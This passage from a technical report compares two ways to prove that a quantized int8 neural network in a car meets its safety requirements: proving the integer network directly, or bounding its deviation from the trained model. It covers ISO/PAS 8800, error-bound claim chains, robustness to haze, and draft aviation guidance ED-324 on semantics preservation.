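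The rules for tools are also unfinished. Ansys expects another standard, ISO 22440, to consolidate ISO/PAS 8800's clause on AI development frameworks and tools. According to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the ISO 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Requirements that allow some failures

Many requirements for camera networks are percentages, which neither route is designed to prove. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and derives the requirement that the network detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 meters. The network must also reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how often its detections are correct and how accurately it places them.

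Engineers could use an error bound to transfer such a figure to the integer network. As a simplified example, suppose each frame needs one classification and the real-valued model f is correct in 97% of the test frames, but its top score leads the next-highest by 2ε or less in 1% of all frames. The integer network would then be correct in at least 96%. But running the int8 network on the same frames would be simpler and more accurate. A test on the vehicle's chip makes both verification methods unnecessary for any score on a fixed collection of images.

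A proof is useful when a requirement covers more inputs than anyone can test. In the same example, the network also has to maintain its score in rain, fog and glare. Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to find how much haze the network can tolerate. The selected model still reached 0.90 at a haze level of 0.5. If a formal result like this covers only the trained model, one of the two routes has to extend it to the int8 version.

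Controllers often have firmer limits, such as a minimum braking command in a given situation. These limits have the same form as the properties in this report, so it is possible to prove directly that a controller meets them.

### The two chains of claims

Suppose the example network computes a braking command. Engineers have established that the command must be at least 0.09 for the nine integer inputs around (9, 6). The chip rounds to the nearest integer, but its rule for ties is unknown. The table lists the claims an assessor would have to accept.

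| Claim | Direct route | Error-bound route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit keeps the car safe | at least 0.09 | at least 0.09 | Hazard analysis, or a closed-loop proof |
| The input set covers the situation | nine inputs | the same nine inputs | Analysis of driving situations, input checks in the car |
| The analysed network meets its limit | g ≥ 0.125 | f ≥ 0.164 | Proof |
| The deviation is small enough | not needed | at most 0.071 | Proof |
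| The two proofs fit together | not needed | same inputs and units; 0.164 − 0.071 = 0.093 | Review |
| The verifier's results are correct | usually one tool | usually two tools | Tool qualification |
| The compiled file behaves as assumed | identical to g | within 0.071 of f | Back-to-back tests, compiler qualification |
| The chip runs the file correctly | same claim | same claim | Hardware tests and the hardware measures in ISO 26262 |

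The direct route needs fewer claims, but its claim about the compiled file is stricter, because the error-bound route allows the file to differ from g by up to the bound. For a large network, engineers cannot establish either claim by testing complete inputs. They can get further with the exhaustive comparison of single operations from the previous section, if they also check that the compiler has connected the operations correctly.

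Neither proof helps with the first two claims. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI component. The paper disputes this assumption for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. Proving that the network meets the limit of 0.09 does not make the car safe if that limit is wrong.

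Change control has to keep all the claims valid after an update, so an assessor would want a record of the exact file, toolchain versions, input set and verifier settings used for each proof.

No car maker or supplier appears to have published a safety case that uses either route for an int8 network, though some may have tried, since companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. Hawkins gives a worked illustration but assumes that other work deals with hardware failures and systematic faults in the platform that runs the network. The adaptive cruise control proof by Teuber and colleagues supports several of the claims in the table, from the car's motion to the generated code. However, that code is not int8, and the proof is a research result that does not include the rest of a safety case.

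### How aviation treats the same step

Draft aviation guidance, which does not apply to cars, deals more explicitly with the step from a trained model to its hardware. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), its main aim for implementation is semantics preservation, which means that the trained model keeps its meaning on the final hardware.

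Current practice makes this difficult. A deployment framework imports the model from a training framework, often with little information about its calculations. The deployment framework may also modify the model, for instance by quantizing some matrix multiplications on the fly so they can run on an accelerator.

The draft process puts a written description between training and implementation. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) outlines a workflow in which engineers refine the model into one or more such descriptions before implementing them on the target hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that they must then verify that the implementation correctly replicates the trained model.

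That replication can be exact, bit for bit, if engineers quantize first and describe the integer network. A direct proof about g then applies. If they describe the real-valued model and quantize later, int8 hardware can only approximate it, and they need a bound such as ε.

How much difference "preservation" allows may still be undecided. The 2025 paper proposes its own definition to support both ED-324 and the *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning. According to ELISA, ED-324 is planned for publication at the end of 2026.

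A car manufacturer could adopt the written description without waiting for ISO. The description would specify every weight, scale and rounding rule of g before the compiler runs. Engineers could then use it for both the proof and the back-to-back tests under ISO 26262, so that both refer to the same model.
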